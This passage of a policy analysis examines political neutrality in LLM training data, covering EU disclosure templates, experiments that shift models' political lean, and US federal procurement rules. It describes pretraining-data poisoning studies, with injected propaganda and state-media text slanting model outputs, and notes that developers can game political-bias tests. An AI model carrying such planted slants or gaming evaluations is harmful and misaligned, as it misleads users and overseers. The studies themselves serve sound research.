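Developers of fully open corpora disclose the most, much more than European law requires. The Allen Institute released the data for Olmo 3, which allowed Ceron and colleagues to audit it, and the Swiss AI Initiative published the data-preparation code for its Apertus models.

| What an auditor needs | Olmo 3 release | EU template |
|---|---|---|
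| Sources, with amounts | Yes | Names of the largest crawled sites, without amounts |
| Filtering rules | Yes | General measures on copyright and illegal content |
| Removed documents | Outsiders can rerun filters on public crawls | No |
| Mixing weights and repetition | Yes | No |
| Left-to-right ratios | Measured by outside researchers | No |

### The EU template

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), issued on 24 July, sets out the form. The duty began on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

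The summary covers post-training as well as pretraining. But the Commission wrote the template mainly to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, and it has no questions about political content. It doesn't require the exact mix of sources, and it has only three size ranges for text, the highest being "more than 10 trillion tokens". Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises this lack of detail, noting that the organisation had proposed precise figures for size and composition. The section on removing illegal content expressly excludes data selection practices, such as filtering to improve a model's abilities.

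The list of crawled websites is the most promising field for a political auditor, who could look up the political lean of each news outlet on it. A provider must name the top 10% of sites by amount of text scraped, while a small company must name the top 5% or 1,000 sites, whichever is fewer. But the list gives no amounts, so five left-wing and five right-wing newspapers would look the same whether the left-wing ones supplied a tenth of the text or nine-tenths. It ranks sites by the text collected rather than the text left after filtering. It shortens each address to a form like "example.com", which merges every WordPress blog into one entry. It also covers only the provider's own crawling, so a company that takes its web text from Common Crawl can name that archive instead.

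### What companies have disclosed

Compliance started slowly. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They graded the five documents they found on 242 points. Apertus scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, while a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. The scores reflect how well a summary fills in the template and helps people use their legal rights, so a high score doesn't mean that anyone could use the summary to calculate the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text.

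By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a public tally from Trinity College Dublin, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to lack one. The summaries have not given much detail. In August, the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, and that most of those using Common Crawl didn't say which version.

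OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is typical. It gives categories such as "legal and government resources" and "community and general-interest sites" where the template calls for website names, and none of the categories is for news sites. It mentions filters for quality, safety, personal information, copyright infringement and illegal content, but not the word lists, classifiers or thresholds they use. An outsider could not use the summary to test any of the four curation targets or to check whether OpenAI's rules were neutral.

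The Commission may yet get more information, since its AI Office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. California has a weaker law, AB 2013, which requires developers to provide a high-level summary of their datasets. Shen and colleagues note that it assigns enforcement to no agency and that the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic general. Companies have a reason to stay vague, because a detailed list of sources could help copyright holders sue them.

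Published political ratios would need checking too. Fisher and colleagues modelled their proposed political label on food labels, which governments have policed badly, according to Shen and colleagues. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of sampled products were mislabelled for vitamin A and C content, yet regulators later stopped random checks. A company that measured its own corpus could also choose the classifier and axes that made it look best.

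### Whether disclosure is a kind of neutrality

Disclosure alone doesn't make curation neutral. A political party could train a model only on its own speeches, publish them all, and satisfy the strictest disclosure rule. Publishing the rules is one of the five conditions of procedural neutrality, and outsiders need it to check the other four.

Disclosing a corpus's contents is better understood as a substitute for neutrality. It lets each reader judge the same corpus against a different target, instead of offering a single verdict. How fairly it does this depends on what the curator releases. A table of ratios covers only the political axes the curator chose, which may leave out the views a monarchist or an anarchist cares about. With the text itself, or a random sample large enough to include those views, these readers could do their own count.

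## Whether balancing the corpus balances the model

People who ask for a neutral corpus usually care about the answers of the model trained on it. A model's political stances correlate with those in its corpus, but only experiments that change the training text can show how much a curator could change the model's answers.

### Changing the text on purpose

*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment that continued the pretraining of two small 2019 models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The researchers used six collections of similar size, made up of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites and from Reddit. They then gave the models the Political Compass questionnaire, whose economic and social scores run from −10 to +10. Left-leaning text generally moved a model left and right-leaning text moved it right,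 but most shifts were small. The clearest exception was left-leaning Reddit text, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03. Training on more partisan text, or for longer, did not push the scores to the extremes.

Feng and colleagues conclude that Reddit text has more influence on social views and news has more on economic ones. But by their own averages, Reddit text moved RoBERTa more than news did on both scales.

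Later experiments mostly used fine-tuning, which needs little text. In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) shifted Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to the left or right with between 2,300 and 11,000 examples. They built the examples from posts on Truth Social, a conservative network, and on Democratic forums on Reddit. GPT-4 scored the models' answers for political lean, but the published list has only five prompts, two of them identical, so the experiment is better evidence of the direction of the shift than of its size.

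Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) made a more even comparison in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* They took 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements from English-language party programmes and built two sets of 20,000 training examples. One set taught a model to prefer the left-wing response to each statement, and the other the right-wing response. Both sets moved Phi-3.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B in the intended direction on most of eight policy issues, but the right-leaning set moved them much further, which Weeber and colleagues attribute to the models' left-leaning starting point. When they asked the models for opinionated summaries instead of agreement or disagreement, almost all still leaned left, though those with right-leaning training leaned left the least.

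Choosing statements with the Manifesto Project's RILE index instead of by policy issue produced smaller shifts. Language mattered less than this choice, since training in English shifted answers in German, French, Spanish and Italian almost equally. Fine-tuning can also aim to make a model's arguments more diverse instead of moving them toward one side. Weeber and colleagues mention a 2024 project in which Stammbach and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B for this purpose on data from a Swiss voting-advice website.

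*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on matched political text from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, xAI's machine-written encyclopedia, and measured how often the model adopted the positions of left-leaning and right-leaning users in debates. After training on Wikipedia, the model adopted left-leaning users' positions more often than right-leaning users', by 13.1 percentage points. After training on Grokipedia, it adopted them 1.2 points less often. Other research places Grokipedia's political content to the right of Wikipedia's, but that doesn't make Grokipedia balanced, so a nearly even model is weak evidence that its training text was balanced.

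### Whether the effects survive post-training

Post-training could undo the effects of curating pretraining text, but in *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found an effect that survived it. They continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B on government-scripted Chinese news articles, then gave the model standard post-training in English. After only 6,400 articles, its answers to questions asked in Chinese about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. This figure doesn't measure how much more favourable the answers were, but some changes were large. The original model's output described China as an autocracy, while the output of the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles denied that it was one.

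Other state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates had a smaller effect than the scripted articles, and a random sample of Chinese web text had the smallest. But the web sample did not exclude all official influence. Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus, and found that 1.64% of documents shared long passages with state-coordinated media. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a curator who removed those sites would miss most of the matches. Messing, a co-author, reports that newer models complete phrases from state media at substantially higher rates than the models in the original study.

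Post-training weakened the effect much more in an experiment by Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They added text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, to the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They then measured how often each model preferred the favoured company, before and after ordinary fine-tuning. These are the results when the added text made up one token in a thousand:

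| Parameters | Shift before fine-tuning (points) | Shift after fine-tuning (points) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | 40% |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

The larger models kept less of the effect, yet Waight and colleagues found a lasting effect in a model ten times the size of the largest of these. Language may explain part of the difference, because they post-trained their model in English and tested it mainly in Chinese. English training carried over well to other European languages in Weeber and colleagues' experiment, but it may carry over less well to Chinese, which shares few tokens with English. Timing may also matter. The Llama model was trained on the scripted articles just before post-training, whereas Graf and colleagues mixed their text in throughout pretraining.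 A preference between car makers may also be easier to remove than a political outlook. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

### Why equal text can produce unequal answers

If a curator brings the example corpus to a left-to-right ratio of exactly 1.0, the model may still lean left or right, because the amount of text from each side is only one influence on what it learns.

The effect of text on a model needn't be proportional to its amount. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising the share of added text from 0.001% to 0.01% of tokens increased the shift before fine-tuning from 11.2 to 18.7 points. Another tenfold increase added only 0.3 points. The added text probably had little opposing text to compete with, so a model's position on a dispute with thousands of documents on each side may follow the proportions more closely.

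If a curator copies one side's documents to match the other side's total, the model will learn less from the copies than from the other side's original text. But repeating an idea in many separate documents may strengthen its effect. Waight and colleagues suggest that an institution has the most influence when it produces a lot of text with consistent phrasing. If so, a party whose supporters all use the same slogans could gain more from each document than one whose supporters argue among themselves.

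Writing quality matters too. Agiza and colleagues found that raw social media posts were less efficient at shifting a model than well-structured answers that a larger model had written based on those posts. If one side of a corpus consists mainly of policy papers and the other mainly of short angry posts, a model may not learn both sides' arguments equally well, even from equal numbers of tokens.

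A model also picks up cues about who is speaking. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B that separates Republican from Democratic text. Scoring tweets along this direction correctly ranks a random pair, one from each party, 94.5% of the time. Strengthening or removing the partisan component while the model was writing systematically shifted its output. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models with 200,000 invented personas and found broader shifts in expressed ideology in the larger models. A model trained on a balanced corpus could therefore sound left-wing when talking to left-wing users and right-wing when talking to right-wing users.

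Post-training then adds its own slant. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites research in which models were near the centre after pretraining and moved left when trained to follow instructions. One hypothesis is that they moved because the people who write the training examples for this stage tend to be young, well educated and liberal. A curator who corrected only the pretraining text would be working on the stage at which those models leaned least.

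### Keeping text that nobody wants repeated

Including text that a model should never produce in its corpus can make it easier to train the model not to produce such text. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes pretraining models on different amounts of toxic text. Models trained on more of it were better at recognising toxicity, and their internal representation of it was more distinct from other concepts. They produced more toxic text at first, but post-training methods could remove this behaviour more easily. Too much toxic text may reverse the benefit, and the best amount is unknown.

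The experiment did not cover partisan text, but Feng and colleagues' results are consistent with its findings. They trained versions of RoBERTa on left- or right-leaning text, then trained each version to detect misinformation. The versions with right-leaning text were better at catching misinformation from left-leaning outlets, and vice versa. Combining the partisan versions gave an accuracy of 90.9%, compared with 88.6% for the best single one. Deleting propaganda from a corpus may therefore make a model worse at recognising it.

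### Setting a target for the answers

Companies can instead set a target for a model's answers and choose whatever corpus and post-training meet it. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets a goal of equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis for opposing viewpoints. Its test uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. A pair might consist of one request to argue for the Democratic approach to health care and one to argue for the Republican approach. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the two answers were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model had refused.

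On even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Even the high-scoring models often left out opposing views. Opus 4.1 acknowledged them most often, in 46% of its answers. Anthropic ran its own models with the standing instructions from its Claude app but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any, and it says such instructions can appreciably change the results.

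Using a Claude model to grade Claude's answers is an obvious concern, so Anthropic also tried GPT-5 as a grader. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two models differed most when one answer in a pair seemed helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. GPT-5 sometimes passed these pairs.

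OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) defines bias by five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The test has about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics in five wordings, from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. A GPT-5 model scores each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1. Earlier models scored up to 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Angry liberal prompts produced more biased answers than angry conservative ones did.

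OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all responses would equal 1% of the political ones.

The Washington Post's test in June 2026 produced much less favorable results. OpenAI's model gave mostly left-leaning arguments, and only one of its answers was wholly right-leaning. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* identifies that model as GPT-5.5 and reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70% of its answers. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave wholly left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. Even Arya, which the right-wing network Gab says it built on conservative principles, argued for the left 12 times as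 often as for the right. The test had only about 30 questions, so a change in one or two answers could change that ratio a lot.

Schaul asked every question five times and had another model sort the answers, which showed that the shares were fairly stable. OpenAI said it could not reproduce the findings, and Google said it could not reproduce Gemini's one-sided answers. Anthropic objected to the 30-word limit.

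The Post and company results can all be correct, because the tests measure different behaviour. Anthropic's test checks whether a model helps both sides equally, while Schaul checked which side a model argues for when asked a question. A model that writes equally good essays for and against the death penalty, but calls for abolition when asked whether to keep it, would pass the first test and fail the second. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* describes a similar difference between the views models express on abstract statements and their choices on concrete policies.

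### The same choices in a different place

Each test needs a list of topics, an idea of balance and a grader, so the people who run it still have to choose an axis, a midpoint and the views that count.

| Choice | Anthropic | OpenAI | Schaul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | 150, mainly American | 100, from US party platforms and cultural debates | Over two dozen American researchers' questions |
| A good result | Equal help for both sides | Few of the five faults | Arguments from both sides |
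| Main grader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 thinking | A reporter |

The choice of topics raises the problem of axes again, because a model's overall score depends on how many topics come from each axis. Suppose a model is even-handed on 98% of economic pairs and 80% of social ones. With 75 topics of each kind it scores 89%, but with 30 economic and 120 social topics it scores 84%. Anthropic gives every pair equal weight and suggests that a better test might weight topics by their importance to the public. That would require an opinion survey, which raises the same questions about whom to ask and when.

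The grading instructions in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) define a balanced answer as midway between a left-wing sample text and a right-wing one. Like a midpoint between two parties, this one moves if either sample becomes more extreme. Comparing the answers to paired requests directly seems to avoid this problem, but the requests have to be equally partisan. In one of OpenAI's examples, the mildly conservative question is about the costs of an "open" border, and its liberal counterpart is about why conservatives oppose immigrants. Each contains an assumption the other side would dispute, and people could reasonably disagree about which is more slanted.

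Tests from other countries place the political centre differently. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a test, based on a candidate quiz from Denmark's 2022 election, that placed chatbots at the centre or left of it. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* had models vote on motions from three European parliaments and also found left-leaning or centrist positions, along with a negative bias towards right-conservative parties. These results make it less likely that the leftward lean comes only from an American idea of the centre.

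Someone also has to decide which views a model should present. OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", and Anthropic wants several perspectives where people lack an empirical or moral consensus. Both standards leave open who decides whether a viewpoint is legitimate or a consensus exists. Paired requests cover only two sides, so a model could treat Democrats and Republicans equally while misrepresenting libertarians and socialists.

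### What a target for answers gains and misses

Testing a model's answers makes these choices easier to inspect. A critic can read a few hundred prompts in an afternoon, which nobody can do with billions of documents. Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, so critics can reweight the topics or write new pairs and run the test again. Outsiders can also test models whose corpora are secret, as the Post did.

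An answer test also measures the combined effect of the corpus, post-training and any standing instructions. If it reveals a problem, the developer can often fix it without discarding text. Anthropic, for example, uses reinforcement learning to reward Claude for traits such as discussing politics without revealing a partisan identity. Changing the corpus instead would mean training the model again, and the new ratio might not have the intended effect.

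But a test covers only the situations its designers thought of. The Anthropic test uses single short requests, so it could miss a slant that builds up over a long conversation. Developers can also train a model until it does well on familiar questions without changing how it answers others. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that, in a broader test by Forum AI, four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time. Nearly 36% contained a factual error, which a test of even-handedness alone might not detect.

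Some political effects of training text don't appear in the opinions a model states. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, models trained on left-leaning text were generally better at detecting hate speech against Black people, and those trained on right-leaning text were better at detecting it against white people. A company could use such a model to moderate a forum without asking it a political question.

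The corpus also matters more to anyone who builds on a model without post-training. In Graf and colleagues' largest model, fine-tuning removed most of the shift that the added text had caused. A test of the finished chatbot would show only what remained, while a company that downloaded the pretrained version would start with the full shift.

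## Whether the 2025 US order on "woke AI" reaches training data

A company that sells language models to the US government must meet a legal requirement for political neutrality, so it needs to know whether the requirement covers only the model's answers or also the text it was trained on. The rules begin with a presidential order of July 2025 and continue through contract terms that took effect in October 2026. Their wording on training data changed several times in between.

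### The order and the budget office's memo

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models "developed in accordance with" two Unbiased AI Principles. The first is truth-seeking. When users ask for facts or analysis, a model must be truthful, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete.

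The second principle, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate their answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments into an LLM's outputs", unless users ask for those judgments or can easily find out about them.

The order's word "developed" describes how a company makes a model, but both principles concern what the model produces. The order mentions datasets only once, in its definition of a language model. It lets vendors be transparent about ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives), specifications, evaluations or similar documents. Agencies are to avoid demanding model weights or other sensitive technical data where practicable, and most companies would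 probably consider their training corpus sensitive technical data.

The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president. OMB's guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), lists four things that agencies must request from every vendor: an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way for users to report outputs that break the principles, and "Model, System, and/or Data Cards". These cards summarize how a developer made and tested a model, system or dataset. Because of the "and/or", a vendor can meet the minimum with a model card that barely describes the corpus.

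Agencies may ask for more information if they think their planned use requires it. The optional questions cover pretraining and post-training, but the one most relevant to the corpus is about steps that affect the "factuality and grounding" of outputs, which concerns truth-seeking. Questions about political bias appear under model evaluations, where the memo suggests testing pairs of prompts, much as Anthropic does. When agencies build their own models, Vought expects them to document how they did the pretraining. A government team that builds a small model therefore has a clearer duty to describe its training than a company selling a large one.

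Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), a law firm alert, treats the memo mainly as a set of disclosure duties. That is a fair description of the rules on what information vendors must hand over, but the memo also directs agencies to make compliance with the principles a condition of payment. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director extends it, while the order has no expiry date.

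### How the contract clause changed

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs purchasing contracts that agencies across the government use. Its draft clause *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, published in March 2026, required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that AI systems followed the two principles. The clause named DEI as an example of dogma and repeated the ban on intentionally encoding partisan judgments in outputs. It also let the government test systems at any time for "unsolicited ideological content", using benchmarks the government did not have to disclose. The neutrality terms did not mention training data.

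The second draft, published on 17 June, named training data. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) quotes the new ban, under which a contractor could not "intentionally introduce or embed partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs "through methods such as training data selection". The ban also listed fine-tuning, system prompts, reference documents that a model looks up, and other configuration choices. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, observe that the draft no longer named DEI but was stricter in another way, because it dropped the words "commercial efforts" and so required contractors to ensure compliance.

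GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer and then issued a final version, which took effect on 19 October. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), GSA removed the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments, and with it the reference to selecting training data. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" to answer factual questions and to put accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first. They must also report, within seven days, any material change that materially increases bias in a model's outputs. Under that term, a developer could replace half of a corpus without reporting it if the model's outputs became no more biased.

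The government kept its right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" and for "other factors determined by the Government", and it can suspend a model at any time. If it ends a contract for cause, the contractor may have to pay the cost of removing the model, up to 25% of the value of the affected order. Contractors must also supply documents and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles" on request, although the clause no longer lists those principles (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

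Other agencies have their own terms. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), issued in May, goes further on training data than the final GSA clause. Contractors must warrant that they used reasonable processes to promote factual outputs, including "curated data sources". They must also give advance notice of known, disclosable changes to training data sources that are likely to affect a model's accuracy, neutrality or safety. But the clause defines neutrality by a system's behaviour, which must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default.

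The Pentagon followed with a memo on 20 October. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the memo makes compliance with the order mandatory but provides templates that each part of the department can adapt. One template is for choosing which transparency requirements suit a purchase, so a vendor might have to answer detailed questions about training for one contract but not another.

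| Text | Neutrality rule | What it covers in training |
|---|---|---|
| Order, July 2025 | No hidden, intentional judgments in outputs | Models "developed in accordance with" the principles |
| OMB memo, December 2025 | Same as the order | Optional questions about pretraining and post-training |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | "Commercial efforts" to follow the principles | Development in general |
| Energy clause, May 2026 | No systematic favour in default answers | Curated sources, and notice of changed sources |
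| GSA draft, June 2026 | Contractors must "ensure" compliance | No slanting of outputs through "training data selection" |
| GSA final clause, October 2026 | Government may test for ideological content | "Reasonable efforts" to train for accuracy |

### Three readings

Lawyers could read these texts in at least three ways:

- **Outputs only.** The rules cover what a model writes, and the make-up of its corpus is irrelevant.
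- **Evidence of intent.** The rules cover outputs, but a developer's choice of training text can help to prove that a slant was deliberate.
- **Corpus duty.** A developer must give the corpus itself a politically neutral composition.

The outputs-only reading fits most of the wording, including the GSA and Energy tests. It fits less well with the word "intentionally" in the order, because an agency can't tell from an answer alone whether anyone meant it to lean left. The lean might come from an instruction, from fine-tuning examples, or from what people happen to publish on the web.

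On the evidence-of-intent reading, the developer's records help answer that question. Suppose two developers both remove the right-wing forum that supplies 2,000 documents in the example corpus. The first does it because some threads contain slurs, while the second developer's emails show that staff wanted fewer conservatives in the corpus. The two corpora are identical, so the models should behave alike, but only the second developer set out to slant the model. The June draft fits this reading best. It named training data selection as one way of slanting outputs but still required intent, so no particular mixture of text would have broken the rule by itself.

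The phrases "developed in accordance with" in the order, "train" in the final GSA clause and "curated data sources" in the Energy clause could support reading the order as imposing a duty on the training corpus. But none of the texts sets a ratio, an axis or a midpoint for training text, so a contractor could not know when it had met that duty. The order also told OMB to avoid over-prescription and to let vendors take different approaches. The GSA and Energy wording about training concerns accuracy, so any curation target it implies would be to weight sources by reliability. In the example corpus, that would increase the left's lead, which is unlikely to have been the aim of an order against "woke AI".

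The evidence-of-intent reading of the order is therefore the most convincing. The final GSA clause no longer bans intentional slanting, so the outputs-only reading is better for that clause, though it also includes a modest duty to train for accuracy.

### A filter, an offset and an untouched corpus

How one reads the order matters for ordinary decisions about data, such as whether to use a toxicity filter, add text to offset a measured slant, or do nothing about politics.

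| Developer | Outputs only | Evidence of intent | Corpus duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a toxicity filter | Complies if the answers pass | Complies if the filter had a non-political purpose | Must correct any political effect of the filter |
| Adds text to offset a slant | Complies if the answers pass | Must show that the aim was balance | Complies if the corpus reaches the required balance |
| Does nothing | Complies if the answers pass | Complies, because nobody chose the slant | Fails if the corpus leans |

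The toxicity filter has an obvious non-political purpose, but some uses of it are risky under the order, which counts "suppression or distortion of factual information about race or sex" as DEI. A filter that removed crime statistics by race because a classifier labeled them offensive might fit that description. The law firm Baker Botts warned that GSA's March draft gave no standard for telling ideological content from a legitimate safety measure. The firm added that agencies might treat a company's tests for demographic bias as prohibited ideology, even though state laws increasingly require such tests. A developer who has recorded the reason for a filter and kept a sample of what it removed could more easily answer such a charge.

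The developer who offsets a slant would have the most to explain, despite having worked hardest on neutrality. Repeating the right-leaning documents 1.5 times may make a model's answers more even, but it is also a deliberate, political selection of training data. Under the June draft, a critic could have argued that the developer had embedded an ideological judgment about where the midpoint lies. The developer could reply that a judgment about balance is not partisan if the same rule would apply to a slant in the other direction. Publishing the multiplier would also help, because the order allows judgments that users can readily find out about.

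Agencies may be more suspicious of some corrections than others. The example corpus leans right on the economy, so a developer might add 4,000 left-leaning documents about taxes and wages to balance it. An agency that objected to this after accepting extra right-leaning text on social questions would be enforcing a preference for one side.

A developer that does nothing about its corpus's political lean is safest where the rule depends on intent. The pretraining sets that Ceron and colleagues sampled all leaned left, but that doesn't show that anyone intended this. The Energy clause gives such a developer less protection, because its ban on systematic favour doesn't mention intent. If the department finds a material, systematic bias, the contractor has to fix it at no extra cost. A developer could usually do that by adjusting the post-training or the system prompt, without changing the corpus.

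### The axis and midpoint behind "DEI"

The order does not define a political axis, but its examples suggest one. Under DEI it lists "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism", along with discrimination by race or sex and manipulation of how models depict people. These are all American disputes about race and sex, and the views it condemns are mostly on the left. It gives no examples from economics or foreign policy, or of right-wing dogma.

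A developer who filtered out only the dogma the order names could end up with a right-leaning corpus. Suppose the curator of the example corpus deletes left-leaning documents on social questions until 8,000 remain, the same number as on the right, and leaves the economic documents unchanged. The whole corpus then has 20,000 left-leaning documents and 24,000 right-leaning ones, and the ratio of left to right has fallen from 1.5 to 0.83.

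The examples also imply where the political midpoint lies. The order presents systemic racism as part of a dogma, whereas viewpoint balance would treat its existence and extent as a dispute. In Hallin's terms, the order moves one side of that dispute from legitimate controversy into deviance. Some of the listed concepts include testable claims, such as that unconscious bias affects hiring. Officials might disagree about whether a model that summarised the research on hiring was being truth-seeking or dogmatic.

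Supporters can reply that "such as" introduces an example and that the rule covers any dogma. Laws often name the problem that prompted them. Vought restated the principle without mentioning DEI, and GSA removed the reference from its June draft, so the contract language became more even-handed than the order, which still names DEI. The reversal test is useful here too, because if a later president kept every rule but replaced "DEI" with "Christian nationalism", many supporters of the present order would probably doubt that officials would treat both sides alike.

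### When truth-seeking and neutrality conflict

As written, the two principles are compatible, because answering truthfully doesn't mean manipulating the answer in favour of a dogma. If a civil servant asks whether fraud decided the 2020 presidential election, a model can answer no, and the order gives no reason to add an opposing view for balance.

The Department of Energy makes this harder by requiring that default responses do not "promote or disadvantage" any viewpoint. A truthful answer about the 2020 election disadvantages a popular viewpoint. The contractor would have to argue that the clause protects only opinions about values, although its wording contains no such limit.

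The order's principles can conflict when people disagree about what is true. Officials who consider a research field ideological may treat its findings as dogma, while the developer regards them as the scientific inquiry that the order says to prioritise. What counts as neutral then depends on who decides which claims are factual.

Accuracy and neutrality can conflict in a corpus even when nobody disputes the facts, because filtering for accuracy can make the corpus more politically lopsided. GSA's final clause reduces this problem because it requires contractors to pursue accuracy but doesn't explicitly require neutrality. The problem returns if a model trained on reliable sources then fails the government's test for ideological content.

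Vought allows for differences between uses, saying that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. Most government work is more like summarising these incidents than debating abortion.

### The case for the order

The order's supporters can point to failures that almost nobody defends. According to the White House, one major model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders when users asked for pictures of them. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for other races. A third gave an answer that a user should not misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. A government that used such a model to prepare teaching materials or historical exhibits would be spending public money on inaccurate work.

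These examples support a rule about outputs better than one about corpora. The first matches an episode in February 2024, when Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people and blamed the mistakes on how it had tuned the system. Rebalancing the training data would have been a strange remedy, because no plausible corpus contains many paintings of black or female Vikings.

Supporters can also argue that the state is a customer. The White House says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but is obliged not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. A government can set terms for the software it buys, and a developer who dislikes them can sell to someone else. Civil servants have to serve the public whichever party is in power, so it is reasonable to expect the same of their tools. Some critics accept part of this argument. Corynne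 McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that "we very much do want to evaluate them for bias".

This argument is weaker if terms meant for the government's copies also change the models everyone else gets. A company can give agencies a separate system prompt at little cost, but it can't afford to pretrain a separate model for them on a separate corpus. A requirement covering the training corpus would therefore work much more like regulation of the private market, which the order expresses reluctance about.

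### Objections from industry and procurement scholars

One objection was that contractors would have to guarantee something they don't control, since many of them resell or build on another company's model and have never seen its training data. Pullin and colleagues warned that the June draft still left contractors to ensure that outside AI providers complied, including providers that might not know they were supporting a federal contract. The Business Software Alliance asked GSA to require only commercially reasonable efforts and to recognise that developers and government customers share responsibility. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the large companies that objected to the June draft, and that Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw it.

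Vought had already acknowledged the problem by telling agencies to expect less information from vendors further from the original developer. The phrase "reasonable efforts" in the final clause also gives the industry much of what it asked for. A reseller who chooses a well-documented model and configures it sensibly has probably made a reasonable effort, even without knowing what was in the corpus.

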